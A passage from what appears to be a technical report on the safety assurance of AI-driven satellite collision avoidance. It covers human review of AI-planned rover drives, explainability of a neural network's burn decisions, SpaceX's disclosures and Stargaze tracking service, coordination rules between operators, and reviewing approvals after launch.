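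On Earth Observing-1, the planning software and its simulator shared a mistake. One rule allowed the transceiver to switch on only if its voltage and current were at the right levels, but those readings were valid only once it was on. The ground testbed had no transceiver and always supplied the "on" readings, so the rule worked in every test. In July 2004 it blocked a real downlink, and operators had to start the transmission by hand. Tran and colleagues say that model errors were the most common kind of anomaly, and that many escaped testing because the simulators were based on incorrect assumptions about the satellite.

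Redundant checks can share errors too, as DART's guidance and collision avoidance did. Code for some of Earth Observing-1's checks was generated automatically, which protects against a slip in one program but not against an error in the description from which all the programs derive. The Perseverance rover can work out its position by comparing its camera views with a map made from orbit, but the processor that does this has faulty memory. The rover therefore repeats the calculation until two answers agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed and the next two matched. Repetition protects well against random memory faults, but an error in the map could make both answers wrong in the same way.

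A human reviewer may miss more errors over time. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous error that the simulator misses. Someone who reviews one plan a day will see such an error about once every three years, and may start reading less carefully after hundreds of good plans. A better planner makes this problem worse because the reviewer gets less practice at finding errors.

The December drives provide little evidence either way, since engineers are likely to read the first plans of a new kind closely. Workload could add to the problem. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates Perseverance's robotic systems, and because of budget cuts JPL replaced only 40% of them. JPL also hopes AI will support drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. A one-kilometre route has about 100 ten-metre segments to review, compared with about 25 in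 the longer December drive. Operators could use the time saved on planning to review plans more closely, but Anthropic expects them to use part of it to fit in more drives.

An operator can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding deliberately faulty plans to their queue, with a separate block to keep those plans from reaching the spacecraft. If reviewers catch all 60 of 60 faulty plans, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on their miss rate for similar errors. Reviewers could also mark the hazards on a map before seeing the AI's route, so that it does not influence where they look.

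## Transparency of design and operation

An operator can test its own reviewers, but outsiders can check only what the operator lets them see. "Transparency" covers at least four kinds of disclosure, and an operator can offer one freely while withholding the others.

| What the operator discloses | Who receives it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Design records, such as the requirements, simulator, reward and test results | Assessors | Whether the evidence supports the assurance case |
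| Explanations of single decisions | The system's own controllers | Whether to veto a decision |
| Decision rules and planned manoeuvres | Other operators | Whether two satellites' plans conflict |
| Regular reports on performance | Regulators, researchers and the public | Whether the system is improving, and how operators compare |

Planned manoeuvres are the easiest of these to verify. SpaceX publishes an updated ephemeris for every Starlink satellite each hour, so anyone with good tracking can compare a satellite's predicted position with its actual one, without trusting SpaceX or knowing how its software works.

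Decision rules are harder to share when they come from training. SpaceX can state its probability threshold in one sentence, but the example satellite's operator can't describe its neural network's decision rule that briefly. If the operator adds a conventional guard, it could publish the limits the guard enforces, such as the largest burn and the latest time for one. Operators of nearby satellites would then know the limits on what the satellite might do, but still couldn't predict its exact action.

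### Explaining a decision in minutes

A model can be explainable in two senses. It may be simple enough for a person to follow directly, like a threshold or a short decision tree. Otherwise, engineers can apply separate methods to the finished model to describe what it did. The ECSS machine learning handbook lists these as "post-hoc interpretation methods", and they are the only option for the example satellite's network.

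Suppose the network plans a burn while the satellite is in contact with the ground, and a controller has ten minutes to veto it. The screen lists influential inputs, with the predicted miss distance first and the covariance second.

A common way to produce such a list is to calculate Shapley values. The method starts from a reference conjunction and switches its inputs, one at a time, to those of the real conjunction. It records how far the output moves at each switch and averages the results over every possible order of switching.

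The formula for the probability of collision is a good test of this method because it is fully known. All probabilities here and in the table are in millionths. In one row of the earlier worked example, the miss was 500 m and 100 m along the two axes, the standard deviations were 250 m and 50 m, and the probability was 18. A reference conjunction with twice the miss distance and standard deviations of 500 m and 100 m has a probability of 4.6. Switching the miss distance to the example's value first raises the probability to 92, and then switching the uncertainty lowers it to 18. In the other order, the probability drops almost to zero and then rises to 18. The miss distance therefore contributes 87 or 18, depending on the order, for an average of about 53. The table adds a second reference that differs only in having poorer tracking.

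| Standard deviations in the reference | Reference probability | Contribution of miss distance | Contribution of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m, 100 m | 4.6 | +52.9 | −39.1 |
| 5,000 m, 1,000 m | 2.4 | +9.2 | +6.7 |

Both rows are correct explanations of the same conjunction, but the uncertainty makes it look safer in one and more dangerous in the other. A controller with ten minutes would have to know which reference the software used and what that choice implies.

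A list of influential inputs also does not show whether they are correct. On DART, such a list would have traced the thruster commands to the navigation estimate without showing that the estimate was wrong.

Counterfactual explanations are more useful. If the screen shows that the network would have waited had the miss distance been above 700 m, the controller can see how close the decision was and compare the 700 m threshold with new tracking data. Another method fits a short rule to the network's behaviour around one conjunction. The rule is easy to read, but it is an approximation and may be wrong for that conjunction.

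What the controller mostly needs is information about the conjunction:

- the age of the tracking data
- whether the other object can manoeuvre, and whether its operator has shared a plan
- the probability of collision with and without the burn
- any other objects near the new path
- the last moment at which a burn would still work

Conventional software can supply all of this without examining the network, and it is just as useful when the network has decided to wait.

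Lists of influential inputs are more useful to an assessor, who has weeks to compare thousands of simulated encounters. If the covariance rarely affects the network's decisions when the collision probability is low, the assessor has good reason to suspect that the network treats every low probability as safe.

### SpaceX's half-yearly report

In its July 2026 filing, SpaceX reports the manoeuvre counts and the threshold, and also names the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often. Tiantie Keji, a satellite that SpaceX lists under the operator GUOX / ZJ Lab, tops the list with 1,809 manoeuvres, or about ten a day. Four of the ten belong to the Earth-imaging company Satellogic. Operators can see from the list how many manoeuvres their satellites cause, and can share better ephemerides or choose a different orbit. But the ten objects account for only 6.5% of Starlink's manoeuvres,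 and the rest involve many other objects that SpaceX does not name.

SpaceX also breaks down the causes of the 22 events in which the risk did not fall as intended.

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites that nobody had yet screened properly | 5 |
| A manoeuvring satellite with a poor ephemeris or none | 2 |
| An outage of the website that distributes warnings | 3 |

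Five of the twelve radar cases involved the same object, RBSP A, which has long booms and an elongated orbit. This detail helps other operators know which object to be wary of and helps tracking services see where to improve.

The filing's omissions matter more for judging the software. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked how many conjunctions were identified and how many led to action. SpaceX gave the number of manoeuvres but not the number of conjunctions, so outsiders cannot calculate how often its satellites do not manoeuvre after a conjunction is identified. The filing also does not describe the decision logic beyond the threshold and some unspecified rules on miss distance.

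SpaceX criticises other operators for covariances that are "unrealistic or overly optimistic" and asks regulators to check the quality of ephemerides, but it publishes no error figures for its own. It does not estimate how many burns later proved unnecessary. It also omits missed detections, some of which would be hard to include because an object that no sensor tracked leaves no record of a close approach. The only software change mentioned in the filing is an update that followed a suspected hardware failure, and SpaceX does not say what the update changed. Readers cannot tell whether a rise in manoeuvres from one half-year to the next is due to changes in the software or in the traffic.

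SpaceX and the FCC share the blame for these gaps. The FCC wrote most of the questions into licences in 2021 and 2022, and none of them covers prediction errors or software versions.

SpaceX repeatedly complains that few of its rivals have to report anything similar. It wants the FCC to require reports from every operator, including those that hold foreign licences but serve American customers. SpaceX has a motive, since this would burden its competitors, but the complaint is fair. The 22 events amount to one for every 9,400 manoeuvres, and without figures from other fleets nobody can say whether that rate is good. An operator that reports nothing may look safer than one that lists its failures.

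Equal reporting would also need common definitions, because manoeuvre counts depend on each operator's threshold. For a satellite like the example, the most informative additions would be the number of times the guard overrode the network, the error in the satellite's ephemerides one, two and three days ahead, and the date of each new network version.

### Stargaze

SpaceX now supplies tracking data as well as using it. It announced its Stargaze service in January 2026 and opened it to outside operators on 25 August, according to SatNews (2026). Stargaze relies on star trackers, the small cameras that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. The roughly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites also detect other objects crossing their view, about 30 million times a day. Software calculates the objects' orbits from these sightings, predicts their paths and issues conjunction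 messages within minutes. Operators pay no fee but must submit their own ephemerides, including planned manoeuvres.

SpaceX compares those minutes with an industry standard of several hours, but that standard was already out of date for the calculation itself. The US Department of Commerce is building a public service called the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), and ExecutiveBiz's *SpaceX Becomes Latest Beta Tester of TraCSS* reported that the service was expected to screen a submitted ephemeris within five minutes. Stargaze's bigger advantage is fresh tracking, since a fast calculation with old positions will miss a burn that another satellite has just made.

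SpaceX's main public evidence for the service is the late-2025 encounter in which another operator's manoeuvre cut the predicted miss distance to about 60 m. SpaceX gives no exact date and names neither satellite. Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026) mentions a scare in December 2025 caused by a Chinese satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. The two are probably the same event, but neither account links them.

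The published figures do not show how dangerous the encounter was, because SpaceX gives no covariance for it. With a combined radius of 5 m and a standard deviation of 100 m in each direction, a miss of 60 m gives a probability of collision of about 1 in 1,000. With a standard deviation of 1 km, the probability is about 1 in 80,000, which is below NASA's threshold for acting.

SpaceX's description of Stargaze also does not state how accurate its positions are. In *Space Domain Awareness*, the rival company LeoLabs advertises an accuracy of better than 15 m for its radar network. That figure is LeoLabs's own and applies to objects' current positions, whereas collision avoidance depends on where they will be a day or two later.

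A proper test would compare predictions with satellites whose true positions are known from GPS. If e is the error in a predicted position and C is the covariance that came with it, the quantity to calculate is

d² = eᵀC⁻¹e.

Over many predictions in three dimensions, d² should average about 3. An average of 12 would mean that errors are typically twice as large as the covariances imply. In the worked example, a covariance that understated the errors by half would lower the calculated probability from 92 in a million to 18 in a million. SpaceX could run this test now because, according to SatNews, outside operators submit precise GPS positions to the service.

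Some limits of Stargaze are public. A government expert told Breaking Defense that it covers only low orbits because "their star trackers aren't telescopes". The Insider quotes a SpaceX manager as saying that Starlink satellites are poor at detecting small objects and that radar data are a valuable complement. Stargaze is therefore likely to work best for large satellites that manoeuvre without warning and worst for fragments, which are harder to see but do not change course.

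### The catalogue exchange

The need for radar data helps to explain a deal that became public in September 2026. SpaceX supplies Stargaze observations in exchange for data from the US military's High Accuracy Catalog, which is more precise than the public catalog. A Space Force official confirmed the deal in Breaking Defense's reporting of 23 September, which EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026) summarises.

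Early retellings, including The Insider's, described SpaceX's access as exclusive and the data as secret. In an update on 30 September, a Space Force spokesperson told Breaking Defense that several companies had such exchanges and that the data were controlled but unclassified. The spokesperson did not say which data SpaceX receives or whether anyone else gets the same data, and the agreement is not public. An unnamed official said that SpaceX may use the data in its own operations but not for commercial benefit. Competing tracking companies fear that the data will improve Stargaze anyway, though Breaking Defense's sources had no evidence that this had happened.

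Secrecy about what data the Space Force and Stargaze exchange creates a problem for safety as well as for competition. To protect against bad tracking, the example satellite's operator might give the network conjunction messages from the Space Force and the guard messages from Stargaze. If either service uses the other's data, one error could affect both the network and its guard, the common-cause failure that the second source was supposed to prevent. The operator cannot rule this out without knowing what the two services exchange.

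Richard DalBello, who used to run the office responsible for TraCSS, welcomed Stargaze but argued that traffic coordination still needs a neutral public system that does not depend on any operator's incentives or terms of service. The Trump administration had tried to cancel TraCSS in its 2026 budget request. Jalopnik's *SpaceX Comes Up With Yet Another New Business Model* objects that the service is not really free, because operators give SpaceX their trajectory data in exchange. The objection has some force, since SpaceX competes with many of them. But every operator ought to share these data for safety, and SpaceX publishes its own. A neutral service would change who holds the data and who can cut off access.

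### Reasons for secrecy

Operators have good reasons to withhold some information. An imaging company's planned manoeuvres can reveal what its customers want to photograph, and a trained network may be the product of years of work on a simulator. Military operators do not want an adversary to know when a reconnaissance satellite will pass overhead. Other countries' radars can locate such a satellite, so secrecy mainly protects its next burn, which is also the information that operators of nearby spacecraft most need.

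Security is the best argument for withholding the network itself. An attacker with a copy could search at leisure for inputs that make it misbehave, such as a false ephemeris that triggers a burn into another satellite's path. But secrecy only slows such an attacker, and operators also need to verify where their messages come from.

These arguments give little reason to hide past prediction errors, the number of times a guard intervened, or the dates of software updates. Disclosing this information would embarrass some operators but would not help a rival or an attacker much.

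An operator can show a few people information that it will not publish. The US military already does this with its catalogue. In an agreement with the imaging company Maxar, NASA describes how analysts at Vandenberg compare a spacecraft's ephemeris with the high-accuracy catalogue and pass on the close approaches they predict. The spacecraft's operator gets the warnings without seeing the catalogue. The military also gives classified briefings to 17 companies, including SpaceX, according to Kratos' *Out of the Silos*.

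An assessor could review the example satellite's network in a similar way. The operator would give the assessor the network, simulator, reward and flight logs under a confidentiality agreement, and the assessor would publish its conclusion, the conditions it tested and its remaining doubts. The operator could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the network's stored numbers that changes if any of those numbers change. The assessor could later compare this hash with one calculated from the network on the satellite to confirm that the operator was still flying the reviewed version.

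Neighbouring operators might want evidence beyond an assessor's assurance. The network's owner could let them submit a limited number of invented conjunctions and see whether the satellite would burn or wait. A few hundred queries would reveal crude faults, such as ignoring the covariance, but not rare ones, and would disclose much less than sharing the network itself. The owner would have to prevent anyone from collecting enough answers to train a copy.

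## When several autonomous operators share an orbit

Two satellites can each pass every safety check and still be dangerous together. Each satellite's assurance case must rely on assumptions about how the other will behave, and the other's avoidance system can make those assumptions false.

### Two safe burns and a collision

Suppose satellites A and B follow circular orbits at 500 km that cross at an angle, and both will reach the crossing at the same moment. Each can raise or lower its path there by 500 m. To raise it, a satellite speeds up by about 14 cm/s half an orbit earlier, because a burn of size Δv changes the altitude on the far side of the orbit by

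4Δv / n,

where n is the satellite's angular speed, about 0.0011 radians per second. The table gives the vertical separation at the crossing.

| | B holds course | B goes up | B goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds course | 0 m | 500 m | 500 m |
| A goes up | 500 m | 0 m | 1,000 m |
| A goes down | 500 m | 1,000 m | 0 m |

Air drag constantly lowers both orbits, so both programs favor burns that raise them. Either satellite can burn safely if the other holds course, but if both burn, they collide 500 m higher. Each burn also delays its satellite by about 0.15 seconds, but the delays are equal, so they do not separate the satellites.

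Both safety arguments are valid, but each shows only that a burn is safe if the other satellite holds course, and each burn makes the other argument's premise false. Further tests or proofs of either program will not reveal the problem if they treat the other object as passive. For example, *Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Kuhl, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes policies for avoiding an object that cannot manoeuvre.

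There is too little time to reveal the clash by exchanging ephemerides, because the Space Force screens every eight hours and these satellites fire their thrusters 47 minutes before the crossing. For two fleets that both replan at short notice, Hejduk and colleagues call the conflict "simply not resolvable" under current arrangements. They add that a very similar scenario led to the 2009 collision between an Iridium communications satellite and Russia's Cosmos 2251. The comparison is doubtful, because Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, describe the Russian satellite as defunct, so it could not have dodged. The collision produced about 2,000 pieces of debris larger than 10 cm.

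Faster screening would help even if nobody had agreed who should move. Suppose two satellites each choose up or down at random, publish their plans, and choose again if the plans clash. The chance of a clash halves with every round. If screening runs every eight hours, six rounds take two days and leave a 1 in 64 chance of a clash. If it runs every minute, ten rounds take ten minutes and leave a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

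### Disputed encounters

Operators usually settle who moves by email or phone. In late August 2019, a Starlink satellite was due to pass close to Aeolus, an ESA science satellite. Borowitz and colleagues recount that, about a week beforehand, ESA asked SpaceX whether it planned to move its satellite. SpaceX said no, because the probability of collision was about 1 in 50,000. The probability later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX did not answer ESA's further messages. ESA moved Aeolus and announced the manoeuvre publicly, and SpaceX then blamed a bug in its email system.

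*Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* attributes ESA's burn to a lack of timely communication, but that explains only the last few days. ESA and SpaceX had communicated successfully at first, but SpaceX's answer depended on a collision probability that soon changed, and the two operators had not agreed what to do if it did.

OneWeb and SpaceX gave conflicting accounts of a 2021 encounter between their satellites. A newly launched satellite for OneWeb's internet constellation was climbing through the orbits of SpaceX's Starlink constellation. OneWeb described a near miss in which SpaceX switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer around it. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss and that OneWeb had asked for the switch-off. In both accounts, the operators dealt with the encounter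 by making one satellite passive.

In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had needed to avoid Starlink satellites twice that year. The United States replied that its tracking had shown no significant probability of collision and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact. The two governments may have used different tracking data or thresholds, and either difference can lead one operator to maneuver while the other sees no danger.

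Operators also disagree about when responsibility begins. On 12 December 2025, a satellite launched three days earlier by the Chinese company CAS Space passed about 200 m from a Starlink satellite. In *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has*, Thubron reports that a SpaceX vice president said nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites, as far as the company knew. CAS Space replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects, and that the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had left its rocket. Both statements can be true, since SpaceX notes in its July 2026 filing that routine screening of new satellites starts a day to several weeks after launch screening ends.

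### Deciding who moves

Operators can decide who moves in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed right of way | Both operators apply one rule to the same facts | They disagree about a fact, or the satellite that must move has no thruster |
| One side always moves | The other side announces its burns early and keeps to them | Both sides replan at short notice |
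| Responsibility changes hands at a set time | Each side knows what the other has already done | The first satellite burns late, or the second has too little time left |
| Machines negotiate | Messages arrive in time and are honest | A message goes missing, or time runs out |
| A central coordinator decides | Every operator takes part and obeys | The coordinator loses contact, or an operator refuses |

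Borowitz and colleagues tested five right-of-way rules by simulating a year of traffic among 5,824 working satellites, with no debris. The satellite that had to move fired its thrusters 24 hours before the closest approach, aiming for a miss distance of 10 km.

| Who must move | Manoeuvres in a year | Share made by commercial satellites |
|---|---|---|
| The heavier satellite | 9,747 | 88.2% |
| The lighter satellite | 9,716 | 82.6% |
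| Military satellites first | 9,534 | 85.5% |
| Commercial satellites first | 10,168 | 98.3% |
| American satellites | 9,805 | 81.9% |

The totals differ by at most 7%, so the choice of rule mainly determines which operators use the fuel. Moving the lighter satellite used less fuel than moving the heavier one, largely because some older, heavier satellites have inefficient thrusters. But that rule also assigned 207 manoeuvres to university satellites, many of which have no propulsion in reality.

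The simulation cannot show how often a rule would prevent two satellites from maneuvering into each other, because it assumes that every satellite can move and that every operator has perfect information and complies. Borowitz and colleagues found that real databases sometimes had missing or conflicting entries for a satellite's mass, owner type or country. Under the "lighter satellite moves" rule, both satellites will move if each operator's records list its own as lighter, and neither will move if each operator's records list its own as heavier.

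Shipping offers an alternative in which both sides act. Finkleman (2016), in *Rules of Engagement in Space Operations*, points out that no vessel has an absolute right of way, and that two ships on a collision course both steer to pass port to port. In orbit, the satellite with the higher catalogue number could go up and the other down. In the worked case, they pass 1,000 m apart if both comply and 500 m apart if only one does. The drawbacks are that two satellites burn fuel instead of one, and that newly launched satellites the Space Force has not yet catalogued would need to be ordered another way.

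### SpaceX's agreements

In 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed that Starlink satellites would make all the manoeuvres needed to avoid collisions between their fleets. In return, NASA announces its satellites' burns at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. This leaves time for screening, which can take up to 16 hours. Hejduk and colleagues consider the agreement effective, despite the burden it places on both operators.

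The agreement works because only one side replans at short notice. With two fleets like Starlink, a satellite in one could make a routine burn to hold its position just as a satellite in the other dodged it. Large fleets also cannot all promise their neighbours that they will move, because if two fleets have both promised this, both will move.

For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX typically uses what it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still distant, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the encounter approaches. SpaceX can still act if the other operator does nothing or too little, and the two operators do not have to discuss every encounter.

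SpaceX's filing does not give a handover time. If it were 12 hours before the closest approach, the passing satellite's operator would have to submit its planned burn at least 28 hours before the approach to be sure of a screening result by the handover. A burn planned later than that could clash with Starlink's. Splitting responsibility by time can also reward waiting. In an example from Hejduk and colleagues, one operator must commit to a burn 24 hours ahead and another can wait until 12 hours ahead, so the second can always leave the burn to the first.

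Outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months when Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres. Much of this difference is probably because Starlink satellites respond to risks far below the industry's usual threshold. As a result, two satellites on a possible collision course seldom both move at the same time. If other large fleets adopt thresholds as strict as Starlink's, this accidental protection against simultaneous manoeuvres will disappear.

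### Starling and CREAM

NASA's four Starling satellites gave the agency a chance to test coordination between two automated fleets. NASA had planned to fly them at 555 km, among Starlink satellites, but its collision specialists advised flying 10 km higher, according to SpaceNews. The fleets still had conjunctions, though the risk was usually too low to require action.

The designers first considered a central service that would accept only trajectories free of high-risk conjunctions. They rejected it because a trajectory that is clear when submitted may not stay clear once space weather changes the predictions. The duty to move would then fall on whichever operator next submitted an update, and operators could avoid it by updating less often. A fairer central rule would require operators to disclose proprietary details, and the coordinator could not force them to comply.

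They designed a fast screening service with a shared board instead:

1. An operator submits a planned trajectory, and the service screens it against all the others, aiming to finish within a minute.
2. The board lists any high-risk conjunction as "none", meaning that neither operator has taken responsibility.
3. One operator marks it "claimed", and the other should then hold course. An operator that cannot or will not move marks it "refused".
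4. The claiming operator submits a new trajectory. If this resolves the conjunction without creating another, the service greys out the entry.

Licensing agencies could audit the record afterwards to see whether operators took their share of responsibility.

In the worked case, A would claim the conjunction, B would hold course, and they would pass 500 m apart. But if the board records A's claim and the confirmation never reaches A, then A may wait while B holds course. Requiring A to acknowledge the confirmation doesn't solve the problem, since the acknowledgment can also be lost. Both satellites therefore need a rule for what to do when an expected message doesn't arrive.

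The team planned to run the experiment for nine months from January 2024, with the risk threshold set artificially low to produce enough cases. People would monitor the systems with kill switches and handle any serious conjunction manually. NASA later reported that Starling accepted responsibility through a screening service built by SpaceX, then planned and flew a manoeuvre by itself to resolve a close approach with a Starlink satellite. NASA describes only one manoeuvre and gives no counts of claims or refusals. The result shows that the process can work when one side claims responsibility and the other holds course, but it is weak evidence about competing claims, late messages or refusals.

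ESA's CREAM project (Collision Risk Estimation and Automated Mitigation), which began in 2020, adds negotiation. *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems* (Gugeanu, 2026) describes its two main parts. AutoCA advises a single operator and includes models trained on past conjunction messages to predict how a conjunction will develop. AutoSTM coordinates operators: it uses rules to identify who is responsible, evaluates proposed manoeuvres, and starts negotiation or mediation when necessary. As described, the trained models forecast risk but do not decide which operator should move.

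Slides from the Spanish company GMV (2024), which leads work on the CREAM prototype, suggest that rules settle 70–90% of encounters between active satellites and leave the rest to negotiation. The analysis of the rules came from a master's thesis at GMV, separate from the CREAM project. Negotiation gives each operator a reason to exaggerate the burden of moving, so the system needs a way to check their claims.

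ESA's *CREAM* (2025) reported a working ground prototype that could issue alerts, propose manoeuvres and support coordination. In July 2026, the project was still planning shadow operations to validate the system. *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Martínez, Cabral and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small demonstration satellite is due to launch in 2027 or 2028. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) addresses the harder problem of several operators whose information arrives at different times.

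### Public coordinators

The US government's TraCSS service screens trajectories and sends warnings, but operators still have to agree on which satellite moves. By 26 August 2026, the service had over 70 satellite owners and operators and was still a pilot because of budget uncertainty, according to *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (Jewett, 2026).

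The Trump administration requested $11 million for the office that runs TraCSS in 2027, down from $52.5 million in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. Congress had rejected a similar cut for 2026. The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told lawmakers that work would continue. He also said the office was considering charging fees and had not decided whether the government or a contractor should own the system. An industry source told FedScoop that TraCSS was already essentially operational. Still, an operator that relies on it has to plan for the service changing owners or closing.

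SpaceX offers an alternative, a coordination platform that is free to all operators and calculates conjunction risks in under a minute, but it is not neutral.

In Europe, 21 civilian operators from the EU and Norway and 14 military operators agreed on shared requirements for space traffic management in June 2026, after two years of work. The Brussels Times reported that the document comes with scenarios describing common situations in orbit, and that only operators can see the full version. Military participation is valuable because military operators are secretive about their engine burns. But the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service have yet to work out how to implement the requirements, so we can't tell from the agreement how any satellite will behave.

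### What an assurance case can assume

The example satellite's operator needs a different assumption for each kind of neighbour.

| Other object | Assumption | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debris or a dead satellite | It will not burn | Its type and tracking history |
| A satellite whose operator has an agreement | It will follow the agreed division of responsibility | The agreement, and past plans compared with actual paths |
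| A satellite whose operator shares plans but has no agreement | Its plans are accurate, but it may also dodge | Past prediction errors and how it has responded to conjunctions |
| A satellite whose operator shares nothing | It will burn no more often, or no harder, than a stated limit | Burns detected by independent tracking |

Starlink satellites encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites from other operators in 2026, and only about half shared their trajectories, according to SpaceX figures in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 approaches within four hours of an unannounced manoeuvre. Most may have been harmless, but SpaceX says it would have lacked the information to avoid a collision if any of the manoeuvres had created a risk.

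Tesla Mag also gives 1 October 2025 as the date of the encounter in which an unannounced burn cut the predicted miss distance to under 60 m, so it was not the CAS Space incident in December. In August 2026, another Starlink satellite received an updated warning 30 minutes before a close approach, too late to fire its thrusters. It turned edge-on to present a smaller target, and the two satellites passed 134 m apart.

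If an operator shares nothing, independent tracking can still show how often its satellite burns. Suppose it burns at random times, once every ten days on average. The chance of a burn in the last 12 hours before an encounter is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. Suppose also that the burn leaves it equally likely to pass anywhere in a square kilometre around the example satellite, viewed head-on. With a combined radius of 5 m, the chance of a hit after a burn is π × 5² / 1,000,000, or about 8 in 100,000. The overall risk is the product of the two, about 4 in a million, which exceeds NASA's target of about 3 in a million after an avoidance burn. If the example satellite can detect and respond to every burn except those in the last hour, the risk falls to about 3 in 10 million.

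The assumption that burns happen at random times is weak, because satellites burn to avoid conjunctions. The neighbour may therefore be most likely to move just when the example satellite needs it to hold course. An average that includes days with few conjunctions would understate this risk.

The operator can instead estimate the furthest the neighbour could move. If tracking has never shown the neighbour's satellite making a burn above 5 cm/s, the formula 4Δv/n gives a maximum altitude change of about 180 m. Passing above or below it by more than 180 m plus a margin for tracking error would be safe against any single burn of that size. The operator does not need to know the neighbour's intentions, but the neighbour could make a larger burn than any seen before, or several small burns that add up. Two satellites on a collision course also cannot both use this method, because each would have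 to move further than the other could.

The simulator used to train the example satellite's network needs realistic neighbours too. If simulated neighbours always dodge, as Starlink satellites usually do, a network rewarded for saving fuel may learn to wait, and could then do so when it meets another satellite that is also waiting. Training will never include the double dodge in the worked case if simulated neighbours never manoeuvre. It should include neighbours that dodge, hold course, burn without warning or depart from published plans. Even then, the simulation will only reflect how neighbours behaved when developers built it, and other operators can change their software without telling anyone.

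## Changes after launch and periodic review

Paterson and colleagues note that the argument in an assurance case holds only as long as its stated conditions do. An approval given at launch therefore starts to go out of date as soon as the satellite, its software or its surroundings change.

### How approval expires

Cancelling a planned software update can undermine a safety case that relied on it. The developers of InnoCube's attitude-control network trained it in a simulator that assumed a planned update would let the satellite's two control computers run together and cancel more of its stray magnetism. Djebko and colleagues report that the project dropped the update for safety reasons. The network still worked because its training had allowed for a 25% error in the cancellation.

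Hardware also deteriorates. In the six months to November 2024, degraded hardware prevented Starlink satellites from fully reducing a collision risk seven times, according to Space Intel Report (2024). Engineers on the mission described in *Learning in Orbit* estimated a 10% chance that radiation would permanently disable the satellite's storage drive within two years. Sensors drift, and recalibrating them changes a neural network's inputs. The expected response, according to *AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (2024), is for operators to retrain networks on the ground and upload the new parameters.

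A satellite's surroundings can change abruptly. In November 2021 a Russian weapons test destroyed the satellite Cosmos 1408. A year later, SpaceX (2022) counted almost 1,700 manoeuvres in six months to avoid the debris, an eighth of Starlink's total. Other satellites also change altitude. Altagrove reports that about 4,400 Starlink satellites will descend from 550 km to 480 km by the end of 2026, so that any failed satellites fall out of orbit sooner. They will pass through the example satellite's altitude on the way down.

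A known change or an incident needs an immediate review, since the next scheduled one might be months away. Scheduled reviews are for gradual changes, such as growing traffic or a drifting sensor, that never produce an event to trigger a review.

### Noticing trouble in service

The simplest onboard check compares each input with its range in the training data, but it misses odd combinations. Suppose that in training, positions became more uncertain whenever space weather got worse, with a correlation of 0.9. A message that arrives during a storm and reports unusually small uncertainty is suspicious, though neither value is extreme. A combined check calculates

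d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the set of inputs, μ is their average in training, and S describes how they varied together. If space weather and uncertainty are both two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If the uncertainty is two below instead, d² is 80. For two inputs that follow a bell curve, only 1 training example in 1,000 would exceed 14. The satellite could respond to a high value by handing the decision to its conventional guard. The check does not help when inputs look normal but are wrong.

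Safety indicators are figures that an operator tracks in service, each with a limit set in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Suppose tests predict that the guard will override the example satellite's network twice a month. At that rate, seven or more independent overrides would occur in fewer than 1 month in 200, so seven is a reasonable alarm level. But if the true rate rose to three a month, the alarm would have only about a one in three chance of sounding within a year. An annual review would be more likely to catch the change, because it would compare about 36 overrides with the expected 24.

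One such indicator could be SpaceX's count of events in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. The count fell from 100 in the half-year ending November 2024 to 22 in the latest filing, although the fleet now makes four times as many manoeuvres. Quieter space weather may explain part of the fall, since 25 of the 100 events happened during severe geomagnetic storms. SpaceX's filings set no limit for this count, so outsiders cannot tell whether 100 should have prompted a review.

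### Models that changed in flight

Developers still train most neural networks for satellites on the ground. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025), a survey, found only two papers on learning on board. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023), an early experiment, proposed on-board training as an alternative to uploading new parameters.

Uploading changes is the more common plan. The PhiSat-1 mission capped its cloud detector at 5 MB so that operators could replace it remotely, according to *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023). Operators usually test a network intensively on an identical payload on the ground before sending it to the Chaohu-1 satellite, as *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) describes. Such testing is harder for SpIRIT, a small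 satellite that can't send its images down directly. Its designers planned to infer the correct labels from other satellites' data and send the labels up for retraining, according to *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Wrong labels could cause errors in both the retraining and any test that used them.

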